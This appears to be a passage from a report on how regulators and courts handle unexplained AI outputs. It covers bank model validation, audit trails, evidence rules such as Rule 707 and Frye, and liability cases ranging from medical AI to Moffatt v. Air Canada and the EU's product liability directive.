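Even when supervisors are flexible, they still require people to take responsibility. Drapeau reports that in April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter about a factory that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit.

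Under guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with an AI medical device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test each one, and the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This works because the manufacturer controls the updates, or can at least make its supplier follow the plan. A firm that rents a general-purpose language model often can't do either.

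### The loan model goes through validation

Nothing prevents the bank from validating its language model by the principles of SR 26-2, even though the guidance does not cover it. Here is how a model rented from a provider would probably do:

| Part of validation | What the bank can do | What it can't do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Define the purpose and compare the model with the scorecard | Explain why the design should produce sound lending decisions | Mostly fails |
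| Data | Check the documents it sends to the model | Inspect the provider's training text | Passes for its own files, fails for the training text |
| Outcomes | Test the model on past loans | Be sure that the results will hold for new loans | Partly passes |
| Monitoring | Track results and rerun a fixed set of files | See changes on the provider's computers | Passes if the provider keeps the version fixed |
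| Supplier access | Negotiate notice of changes and test results | Examine the design of a closed model | Mostly fails |

The scorecard has an obvious conceptual basis, because its developers fitted it to data on which borrowers repaid. The provider trained the language model mainly to predict text and follow instructions. It may still judge loans well, but nothing in its design shows that it should. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models can be more practical than examining theory. Since interpretability tools can't yet explain a whole loan decision, the bank has to rely mainly on comparing the language model with other models.

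Its validators could take 2,000 loans that the bank granted in 2022, of which 80 ended in default, and suppose that the scorecard and the language model would each have refused 400 of them. Here are some invented results for the 80 defaults:

| | Language model would have refused | Language model would have approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Scorecard would have refused** | 28 | 6 |
| **Scorecard would have approved** | 12 | 34 |

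The language model would have avoided 40 defaults and the scorecard 34. But the two disagree on only 18 defaults, of which the model would have avoided 12 and the scorecard 6. If both methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in four. The bank would need to test both methods on more loans before it could claim that the language model is better.

Testing on old loans could also favour the language model unfairly over a scorecard fitted only to borrowers from before 2022. The language model's training text probably includes news from after 2022, which may show which industries and employers later got into trouble. Recommending refusal for someone whose employer collapsed in 2024 would improve its test results, but it won't have that hindsight for future applicants. Removing names and dates from the files would help, though the model might still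 infer the period from wages or interest rates. Loans made after the model's training ended avoid the problem, but most of them haven't had time to default.

Monitoring is easier. The bank can compare refusals by branch, occupation and type of document, and look for patterns like the one at Bhandari's packaging site. It can also rerun the same 200 stored files every week. If two or three recommendations usually change and 15 change one week, the provider has probably altered something. The bank would then know to stop and test again, though it would not know what had changed.

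The bank depends most on its contract for access to the supplier's information. SR 26-2 acknowledges that suppliers may withhold code, data and methods, but still describes it as sound practice to understand a bought model's design, development data and performance. For a closed language model, the bank may get little more than the provider's own test results. It could ask for a fixed version, advance notice of updates and time to test each one before it takes effect, similar to the FDA's change plans for devices. Downloading an open model would prevent unannounced changes and give the bank the parameters, but usually not the training data.

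Whether these results are good enough depends on what the bank wants the model to do. Under Annex 22's approach, the bank could not use the model for a critical decision. Under the FDA's approach, it could reduce the model's influence to a level the evidence supports. For instance, the model could extract income and job tenure, which the bank can check, while the scorecard makes the recommendation. The bank would then lose the model's judgement of the employer's letter, which was much of the reason for buying it.

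## What can be shown to an auditor or a court afterwards?

Validation covers the model in general, but an auditor or a judge may ask about one refusal, sometimes long afterwards. If the applicant in the running case sues a year later, the bank may have to show what happened on the day of the refusal, run the file through the model again, or explain why the model recommended refusal.

The bank needs records to show what happened. They could prove that the model received the employer's letter and that the loan officer signed four minutes after opening the model's page, even if the provider has since retired the model. Running the file again, often called a replay, requires both the records and the model. If a deterministic system returns the same page word for word, the bank almost certainly recorded the right inputs, version and settings. But neither the records nor a replay can explain the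 refusal, because the page the model wrote may leave out what drove its answer, and a perfect replay only produces the same page again.

The best evidence for an explanation usually comes from experiments, such as changing the applicant's neighbourhood and running the application 20 more times. The bank can do this only while it still has access to the model, so it would be sensible to run such tests when it makes the decision, at least for a sample of refusals, and keep the results.

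### What the bank should keep

An audit trail is the stored record of inputs, model version, settings, outputs and human actions behind a decision. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) add that it should record who approved each change and why. In one of their scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable for the customer. Investigators need to know which version was running, which instructions and settings were active, and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. In many firms, this information is scattered across configuration files, software logs and email threads.

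Here is what the bank would need for the loan refusal, supposing it used an agent that looked up the credit record and the lending policy:

| Item | What the bank should store | What only the provider may have |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The exact text sent, including the bank's standing instructions | Any instructions the provider adds |
| Retrieved documents | Copies of the credit record and lending policy as they stood that day | Usually nothing |
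| Model version | The exact version name and any system fingerprint | The parameters |
| Settings | Temperature, seed and length limit | Hardware, software version and batch size |
| Output | The recommendation and all the reasoning it received | The raw chain of thought, if the bank gets a summary |
| Tool results | Each query and reply, with the time | Results of searches on the provider's own computers |
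| Human action | Who reviewed the file, what they opened or changed, and when they signed | Nothing |

A bank can keep careful logs and still be unable to reconstruct a decision. Piernot warns in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence. Many firms don't store all the evidence they could. Their logs record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the retrieved documents or the settings. A contract can secure some of the missing evidence, for instance by requiring the provider to preserve its records once a dispute begins.

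A court also needs some assurance that nobody has edited the records. A common method gives each entry a short code computed from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone later changed the officer's reading time from four minutes to 40, that entry's code would no longer match, and neither would any code after it. A person who controlled the whole log could recompute every code, so the bank should regularly deposit the latest code with an outsider.

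### Logging under the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, to record events automatically while they run. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Banks must store their logs with the records they already keep under EU financial services law. For credit systems, these duties now start on 2 December 2027, and a system already in use by then may be exempt until its design changes significantly.

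The bank should treat six months as the minimum retention period, because an applicant might sue after a year. In the US, Regulation B requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, and the information they used to evaluate it, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision.

The Act is also vague about what logs must contain. It lists specific items to log only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. For a credit system, it requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system's operation. A bank could arguably comply without storing the full prompt, but then it couldn't replay the system's decisions.

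### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Good records don't guarantee that a court will accept what the model produced. In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The side that calls the expert must show that, more likely than not:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods; and
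- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to act as gatekeepers and suggested five factors for assessing a method, none of them decisive on its own: whether it can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it.

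If an expert for the bank relied on the loan model to testify that the applicant would probably have defaulted, the bank could show its written standards for prompts and settings. It could also show how often the model misreads payslips, but not how often its refusals are wrong. Published research on language models in general would be of little help in judging this version with this prompt.

Judges already apply these rules to experts who use AI, as cases in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) show. In *Jackson v. NuVasive* (2025), a Delaware court excluded a damages expert who could not explain how a commercial tool had calculated the patent scores he used. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), a New York court admitted an engineer who had asked ChatGPT to confirm his conclusions after finishing his report. The court saw little risk because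 the opinion rested on his own analysis and decades of experience. An expert who only passes on the loan model's recommendation has no such independent basis for an opinion.

### The judge who tried Copilot

New York's state courts use an older test, from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which requires a method to be generally accepted in its field. Schopf (2024), in *Matter of Weber*, applied it to a language model. The beneficiary of a family trust accused his aunt, the trustee, of keeping a Bahamas property that she should have sold. His expert estimated what the money would have earned in an index fund and cross-checked the calculations with Microsoft Copilot. At the hearing, the expert could not recall his prompt, identify Copilot's sources or explain how it worked.

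Judge Schopf then asked Copilot what $250,000 put into the fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. On three court computers, it returned $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The answers differed by only about 0.3%, but Schopf wrote that any variation called into question Copilot's reliability as a source of evidence. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it, and that the evidence should go through a hearing on the *Frye* test.

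The ruling deals directly with a language model, but its reach is limited. It comes from a trial-level court, so it doesn't bind other courts, and Schopf had already rejected the expert's figures on other grounds. The figures started in 2004, although the trust did not own the property until 2008, and a later version left out the property's actual sale price of $485,000. The opinion doesn't establish which of Copilot's three answers was closest, though this could have been calculated in a spreadsheet from the fund's published returns.

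In *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, Goldman doubts that AI needs a special rule here. An expert who uses a spreadsheet should disclose it so that the other side can check the numbers, and one who uses a chatbot should disclose the prompts for the same reason. That seems right, and disclosure would have been enough to settle *Weber*. It would help less with the loan refusal, because the other side could read the bank's prompt but still couldn't check how the model weighed the employer's letter.

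New York courts do accept evidence from complex software when someone has shown how it works and why it is reliable. Schopf contrasts Copilot with the DNA analysis program in *People v. Wakefield*, which the state's highest court allowed in a criminal case in 2022. Experts in that case had explained the program's formulas at a full hearing and cited peer-reviewed articles about it.

### Proposed Rule 707

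Rule 702 covers experts, which leaves a gap when a lay witness presents a program's output. For example, a police officer might run a photograph through a facial recognition program and testify that it found a match. The officer offers no expert opinion and knows nothing about how the program works, but the jury hears a conclusion that would require an expert if a person had reached it.

The federal judiciary's evidence committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers.

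Of the 59 comments on the rule, three supported it without changes, 27 supported it with revisions and 27 opposed it. The federal magistrate judges' association preferred to see what problems arose before writing a rule that might soon be out of date. The Justice Department argued that the rule "would serve little purpose" because existing rules apply to AI evidence, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Other critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to present AI output without an expert.

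Supporters replied that this already happens. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that AI evidence was reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) gives the committee's central argument, that a party should not be able to avoid the reliability test by not calling an expert. This argument is hard to rebut, because if the expert in *Jackson* could not use a score he didn't understand, it would be odd to admit the same score from a technician who understood it even less.

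The committee's May 2026 redraft meets several of the objections. It refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines, drops the exemption for instruments and requires reasonable notice to the other side. It keeps the four requirements and adds that the party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The court may rely on other proof only in exceptional circumstances.

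Under the accompanying note, judges should consider whether developers tested the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, and "whether the output can be reproduced or audited". If nobody can explain how a black-box system reached its result, they should in most cases find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert explain how the system was trained and show, for example through validation studies, that it rarely makes mistakes.

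Legal scholars disagree about that exception in articles excerpted in the committee's agenda book. Jurs and DeVito (2024) argue that a judge must be able to trace how a system reached its conclusion, which would exclude neural networks. Feigenson and Carney (2025) would accept independent testing instead. They borrow a comparison from a standard AI textbook, which asks whether people would rather trust an aircraft that has never flown but has a detailed explanation of its safety, or one that has completed 100 flights but has no explanation.

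If an aircraft has made 100 flights without a crash, the rule of three shows only that its crash rate is probably below 3%. A court could reasonably rely on this kind of evidence to accept a heavily tested model's reading of a payslip, but not its prediction that a refused applicant would have defaulted, because nobody can check that prediction against an outcome.

Lawyers can't cross-examine an AI system, even a well-tested one. The committee concedes this in its note and suggests that judges warn juries not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. LCJ, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, asks in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* whether anyone can properly test such evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine.

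The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different solution (abstract in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). Witnesses generally can't testify about what another person told them, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, then use the existing hearsay framework to decide which ones to admit. The committee considers the present hearsay rule a poor fit, because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker. Bellin's proposal would at least stop a witness from simply repeating a chatbot's conclusion. According to the abstract, no current rule squarely prevents this.

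Rule 707 is not currently in force. The judiciary's senior rules committee sent it back for further study in June 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The evidence committee then scheduled an October symposium to reconsider whether courts need the rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" it.

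If the rule were in force, its effect on the loan case would depend on why the bank produced the model's page. The rule would apply if the bank used the page to prove that the applicant was a bad risk, because the page would then serve as an expert opinion. It probably would not apply if the bank used the page to show what the officer had read before signing, because the page would then serve as a record of events. A dispute about the reasons in a refusal letter is mostly about what happened, so the bank's audit trail may matter more there than any reliability hearing.

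### The English presumption and the Post Office

English law puts the burden on the party challenging computer evidence. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) explains that courts presume "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time" unless there is evidence to the contrary, and that this includes computers. Until 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence in a criminal case to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed the section after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended a presumption instead.

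The Post Office relied on that presumption when it prosecuted sub-postmasters, who run local branches. Its accounting system, Horizon, showed shortfalls in their accounts. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, based on Horizon data. In December 2019, in a civil case brought by sub-postmasters, the High Court found that software errors could have caused the shortfalls. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute in 2024.

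In principle, the presumption is easy to rebut. Once a defendant has rebutted it, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer evidence is reliable, as Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains. But sub-postmasters saw only a shortfall on a screen. The Post Office, which was accusing them, and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records of known faults that they needed for their defence. A borrower who disputes a bank's model faces a similar problem, and the bank may face it with the model's provider.

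New Law Journal's *Computer evidence under scrutiny* (2025) reported that the Ministry of Justice opened a 12-week call for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. Computer Weekly quoted the justice minister Sarah Sackman criticising "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence. Later that year, Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* still described the presumption as current law and called for urgent reform.

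The presumption makes little sense for language models. If the loan model recommends refusal on one run and approval on the next, the computers may have worked as designed both times, but at least one recommendation must be wrong. A court that presumed the output accurate would favour whichever run the bank happened to keep. The risk is greatest in criminal cases, for instance if a bank's model identified a payslip as forged and prosecutors relied on that finding. Mayer Brown notes that no such presumption replaced the equivalent rule for civil cases, which Parliament repealed in 1995, so a borrower who sues may be better placed than one charged with fraud.

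### Scores that people could not check

In two American cases, people challenged decisions that public bodies had made about them using secret software. They relied on the constitutional right to due process, which requires the state to follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's liberty or property.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the district rated teachers with a program that estimated how much each had improved pupils' test results, and it could fire those with low scores. The software company SAS owned the program and treated its calculations as a trade secret. The district did not check the scores itself, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them with the limited access he was given. A federal court in Texas refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that the procedure was unfair, because they had no meaningful way to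 verify their scores. It rejected their separate claim that the scoring system was irrational.

The ruling let the claim go to trial but did not decide it. The parties settled that October, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores that nobody could verify. The judge's reasoning would apply easily to a public agency that used a rented language model, since a person with no access to the model, prompt or settings could not reproduce the result either. Even with the model's parameters, that person would still need the rest of the audit trail and, for a large model, expensive computers.

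The court in *State v. Loomis* (2016) reached the opposite result. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin. Before sentencing him to prison, the judge saw a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him a high risk for reoffending. The company that made COMPAS kept secret how the program weighed its factors, and Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information.

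Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence and would have imposed it without the score. But it ruled that courts may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports that include the score to carry written warnings, including that the company keeps its method secret, that the score describes groups and not individuals, and that some studies raise questions about bias against minorities.

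The decision binds only Wisconsin's courts, and its reasoning applies poorly to language models. COMPAS used a fixed set of questions, so Loomis could check the answers for errors. A language model takes whole documents as input, and a person who confirmed every fact in them would still not know which ones had affected the output. The warnings may also do little to protect people, because a judge who reads that a score may be biased cannot tell how much, or in which direction, to correct a particular score.

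Neither case would directly help the applicant in the running example, because the constitutional right to due process restrains the state and not a private bank. The applicant would have to rely on credit law and on whatever the bank and its provider had kept.

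## Who is liable when an unexplained output does harm?

Good records can establish what happened, but an injured person still has to find someone who is legally liable for the harm. The professional who relied on the output, the deployer and the provider can each blame the other two.

People injured by someone's carelessness usually sue in negligence, but the applicant who was refused a loan would normally rely on credit or discrimination law instead. Courts in the US and England are reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, and a lender generally has no duty to take care over whether an applicant gets credit. Negligence better fits a hospital case in which an AI tool labels a patient's brain scan as clear, the radiologist agrees, and the patient suffers lasting damage from a bleed they both missed.

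### Duty, breach, causation and damage

The patient has to prove four things and loses if they fail to prove any one of them.

The patient must first show that the defendant owed them a duty of care. The radiologist and the hospital clearly did. The AI provider's duty is less certain, because it never dealt with the patient and its contract may leave every decision to the doctors.

The second is breach, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person in the same position. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) explains that a patient who sues a doctor must show that it was unreasonable to follow the software's output, or to depart from it. Opacity makes this hard, because the patient can't point to a bad step in the tool's reasoning that the radiologist should have noticed. The radiologist also can't defend the decision by giving the tool's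 reasons. The radiologist's best evidence is probably a record of how well the tool had performed on similar scans.

The third element is causation. The patient must show that the defendant's fault caused the missed bleed, and that the missed bleed caused the lasting damage. The tool's opacity affects only the first step. If prompt treatment prevents lasting damage in only 40% of such patients, this patient will usually fail on the second step even if the tool is perfectly readable, because they can't show that treatment would more likely than not have helped. Some courts award partial damages for the lost chance.

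Experiments can sometimes establish the first link without anyone inspecting the model's internals. In the invented tests on the loan file, changing the neighbourhood cut refusals from 18 in 20 runs to 4 in 20. Allowing for chance, the true refusal rate for the changed file is probably between 6% and 44%. So the model would more likely than not have recommended approval if the applicant had lived elsewhere. To run this test, the applicant would need the same version of the model, which only the bank and its provider have.

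The last element is damage, which the patient can prove with scans and medical bills, without showing what the tool did. But a borrower who was refused a loan may never learn that there were grounds to sue.

The number of parties involved also makes liability harder to assign. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* lists software developers, manufacturers, data providers, health care institutions and clinicians among those who may have contributed to a single decision. When nobody can explain the output, it is hard to tell whether the tool was faulty, the hospital used it wrongly, or both.

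### Do black boxes defeat intent and causation?

In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Bathaee (2018) made the best-known argument that legal tests for intent and causation don't work for black-box AI. Courts work out what people intended by questioning them and reading their emails. A black box provides no such evidence, and its owner may not have known what it would do.

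Bathaee describes three kinds of intent test that could fail. The first concerns whether a person intended a forbidden result. Suppose a firm tells a trading program only to make money, and the program learns to place orders that manipulate prices. A regulator who must prove that the firm meant to manipulate the market has little evidence. The second concerns the reasons for a decision, which nobody can supply if the program made it. The third requires proof of intent before a claim can go ahead, as when someone challenges a law as discriminatory under the US Constitution.

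The loan applicant may now struggle to hold the bank liable. Regulation B no longer has an effects test, so a statistical gap between groups is not enough. An applicant generally has to show that the bank treated them differently because of a characteristic such as ethnicity. The bank can truthfully reply that it never told the model to use the applicant's neighbourhood and didn't know that the model had done so.

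On causation, Bathaee argues that people are normally liable only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen, and that the makers and users of a black box can't foresee what it will do. This argument seems too strong. In the legal treatise Bathaee cites, the test is whether the defendant could foresee "the kind of harm" that occurred. A hospital can't predict which scans its tool will misread, but it knows that the tool will misread some and that a missed bleed can cause brain damage. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) proposes asking whether each person or company behaved responsibly given what they knew about the system's tendencies. A court could use test results to answer that question.

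The intent problem also has possible solutions. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that courts could attribute intent to a company that acts through AI, because legal intent has always been more than a report of someone's mental state. Courts regularly infer it from conduct and attribute it to companies, which have no minds. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin) starts from the opposite view, that today's AI agents don't have intentions as humans do. It warns that rules based on intention could therefore shield harmful conduct from liability, and it favours objective standards of behaviour.

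Both replies would help the loan applicant, but only if a court or legislature adopted them. Under an objective standard, the applicant would have to show that a careful bank would have tested its model for the influence of neighbourhood before using it. That is much easier to prove than a hidden motive, but it changes what the applicant has to prove, so Bathaee is right that existing intent tests have a gap.

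Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. When AI only assists a person, courts should look mainly at what that person intended and could foresee. When it acts alone, claims should be easier to prove, and courts should consider how transparent the system was, what limits its users set and how closely they watched it. Selbst (2020) noted in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* that most existing AI tools assist human decisions, in fields such as medicine and financial advice where negligence law or something similar already applies.

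The bank's loan officer shows why the scale is hard to apply. Officially, the officer makes every decision with help from the model. But if the officer spends four minutes on the model's page and signs nearly every refusal, the model is close to acting alone, and the court would need the bank's records to establish this.

### Doctors who follow or override the advice

A doctor who receives an unexplained recommendation risks liability whether they follow it or override it. If the patient is harmed, the patient can argue in the first case that a careful doctor would have questioned the recommendation, and in the second that the doctor ignored a good tool. Some legal scholars expected following the advice to be the greater risk when it was unusual, because malpractice law has traditionally protected doctors who give standard care.

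*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment run in March 2020 on a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults, of whom 1,356 passed the checks and were included in the analysis. Each person read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high. The doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, with higher ratings meaning a lower risk of liability.

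Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed experts, whereas US juries choose between experts hired by each side.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
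|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Followed advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected the unusual dose, gave the standard one | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected the standard dose, gave the unusual one | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Every group gave the lowest ratings to the doctor who rejected AI advice to give standard care. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, refusing it and giving standard care improved the doctor's rating little or not at all. In 2020, people even rated the doctor who followed the unusual advice slightly higher. The effects were weaker in the later study, where the gap among US adults between following and rejecting advice to give the standard dose shrank from 1.9 points to 0.7.

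These ratings suggest that malpractice law may not discourage doctors from using AI as much as scholars feared. They don't measure verdicts, since participants read a short scenario and heard no opposing experts. Neither study varied whether the AI explained its advice, so they don't show whether an explanation would have helped a doctor.

Radiologists seem to run a greater risk when they disagree with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment, published in NEJM AI, in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in a patient's chest. In the brain case, the share who sided with the patient depended on what they read about the AI:

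| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants learned how often its "clear" results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The hospital therefore has a reason to measure its tool's error rates, because it may be able to use them to persuade a jury that a missed bleed was a hard case. But a patient's lawyer could use the same figures to argue that the radiologist knew the tool made mistakes and should have looked more carefully.

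The radiologist's workflow also affected whether people sided with the patient. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who had rejected a correct AI warning. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient. That fell to 52.9% when the radiologist read the scan first without the AI and then again with it. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the extra reading helped the defence but not the patient. In practice, an independent first reading might also catch some of the AI's errors, because doctors tend to accept a machine's suggestions.

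Lawsuits also give a skewed picture of how often doctors are right to override AI. Suppose a tool flags 100 scans and a radiologist overrides it on 60, correctly in 58 cases. Nobody sues over those 58, so juries see only the two mistakes. A radiologist worried about lawsuits might accept false alarms, which would send healthy patients for unnecessary tests or treatment.

### What the case law shows so far

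Few courts have ruled on injuries from medical AI. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, in and outside health care. In some of the medical cases, patients blamed software that managed care or resources, such as a program whose confusing screen led doctors to believe they had scheduled a drug when they hadn't. Other cases involved doctors who relied on software to make a decision, or faulty software inside devices such as infusion pumps.

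*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems* (2023) is closest to the brain scan example. A heart screening program classified a young adult with a family history of heart defects as "normal". The doctors followed this result, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the doctors go to trial, on the argument that they should have scrutinised the result or reached the right conclusion themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the developer's licence gave doctors the final decision. The licence, which the patient never saw, thus helped shift the risk from the developer to the doctors.

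Mello and Guha found that claims against software developers often failed because patients couldn't identify a specific design defect. The patient has to show how and why the software made an error, not just that it made one, and for a language model even the developer may not know. Most states also require the patient to show that a reasonable and safer design existed. Patients who sue doctors have a different problem. AI works better for some groups than others, so it is hard to prove that a doctor should have known it was unreliable for a particular patient.

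Mello and Guha suggest that hospitals judge each AI tool by how likely it is to make errors, how likely people are to catch them, how much harm the uncaught errors could do and how likely an injured patient is to win compensation. A tool that drafts appointment letters carries less risk than one that reads brain scans, although courts have tended to treat AI like any other software.

### Companies that deploy AI

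A company that lets a chatbot speak to its customers will probably have to answer for what it tells them. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It suggested applying for the discount after booking, but staff later said the airline didn't allow this, according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The airline denied liability for information from an agent or representative, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*), and called it "a remarkable submission".

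The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false or misleading information that they rely on and that harms them as a result. Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* that the tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. This was a small-claims decision, so it doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault. The chatbot's opacity made no difference to the outcome because anyone could compare its answer with the airline's policy, so Moffatt didn't have to show why the chatbot got it wrong. The loan applicant has no such text to compare the refusal with.

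A much larger case concerns UnitedHealth, a US health insurer. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) describes a proposed class action alleging that the company used an AI program, nH Predict, to deny care in breach of its insurance agreements. The families of two members who had died filed the suit in 2023. According to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, they allege that the tool overrode doctors' decisions about care after a hospital stay. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* says that STAT, a health news site, reported an internal target to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected.

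No court has decided whether these allegations are true. UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and says it helps inform providers and families about the care a patient may need (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

A judge let some of the claims proceed in February 2025. In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over some or all of the documents the plaintiffs had requested in six of seven categories. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, takes this as a sign that courts may order companies to disclose how such tools work. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the case can go ahead as a class action.

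By August, the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence based on regulated insurance rates. *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) describes one measure of damages as the amount members overpaid for their insurance because of the alleged misconduct. This could avoid part of the opacity problem. If members paid for decisions by doctors and got decisions by an algorithm, they may not have to show what the algorithm did in each member's case.

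In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley is suing a provider of hiring software instead of the employers that used it. He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him by race, age and disability when he applied for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025, she provisionally let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate. If the agency theory succeeds, a provider whose software screens applicants for many employers could be directly liable to the people it screens out.

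### The EU's new rules on defective products

Product liability lets an injured person claim from a manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends this to software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states must pass the necessary national laws by 9 December. The old directive still covers earlier products, but a substantial software update can bring an existing product under the new one.

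The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so one wrong answer doesn't automatically make an AI system defective. But the directive makes proof easier in ways that suit black boxes. Here is how the patient with the missed brain bleed might use it against the tool's provider:

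1. **Ask for evidence.** The patient shows that the claim is plausible, for instance with a second radiologist's report that the bleed was visible. The court can then order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, in a form that people can understand, while protecting trade secrets.
2. **Rely on a refusal or a broken rule.** If the provider doesn't disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the tool was defective. It must do the same if the tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, such as a legal requirement to keep logs.
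3. **Show that a defect is likely.** Suppose the provider does disclose its tests, and they show that the tool misses 3% of bleeds on most scanners but 18% on the type this hospital uses. The patient argues that people are entitled to expect better.
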